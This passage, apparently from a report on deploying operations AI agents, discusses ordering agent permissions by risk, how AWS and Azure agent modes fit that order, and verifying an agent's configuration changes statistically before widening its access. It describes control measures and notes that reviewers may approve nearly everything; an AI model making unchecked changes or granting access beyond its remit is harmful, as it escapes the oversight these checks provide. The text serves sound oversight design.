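A company might reasonably swap some neighbouring rows. Removing a permission that a hospital system needs could do more harm than changing a network route on a test server, and restarting a program can lose unsaved work. But granting access should come later than removing it, because people usually complain when they lose access by mistake and rarely report being given too much.

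The providers' products only partly follow this order. The fixed refusals in AWS Ops Agent fit the last row, but Azure's Autonomous mode can cover both restarting a program and granting access, even though granting access is much harder to check.

Before a company gives an agent the next kind of access, it needs to check the configuration that the agent's changes have produced. A record of approvals is not enough, since reviewers may approve nearly everything. If *n* changes pass a full check without a violation, the company can be about 95% confident that the true violation rate is below 3/*n*. Showing a rate below one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 clean changes, or 15 weeks at 200 changes a week.

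That is longer than many models stay in use. At Honeycomb, each new version of Claude Opus took over most of the work from the previous one within about a month, so a company that upgraded as quickly would never finish the test on one model. It would have to first run each new model through thousands of old tickets on a copy of the system, or keep the agent at its present level of access until the count was complete.
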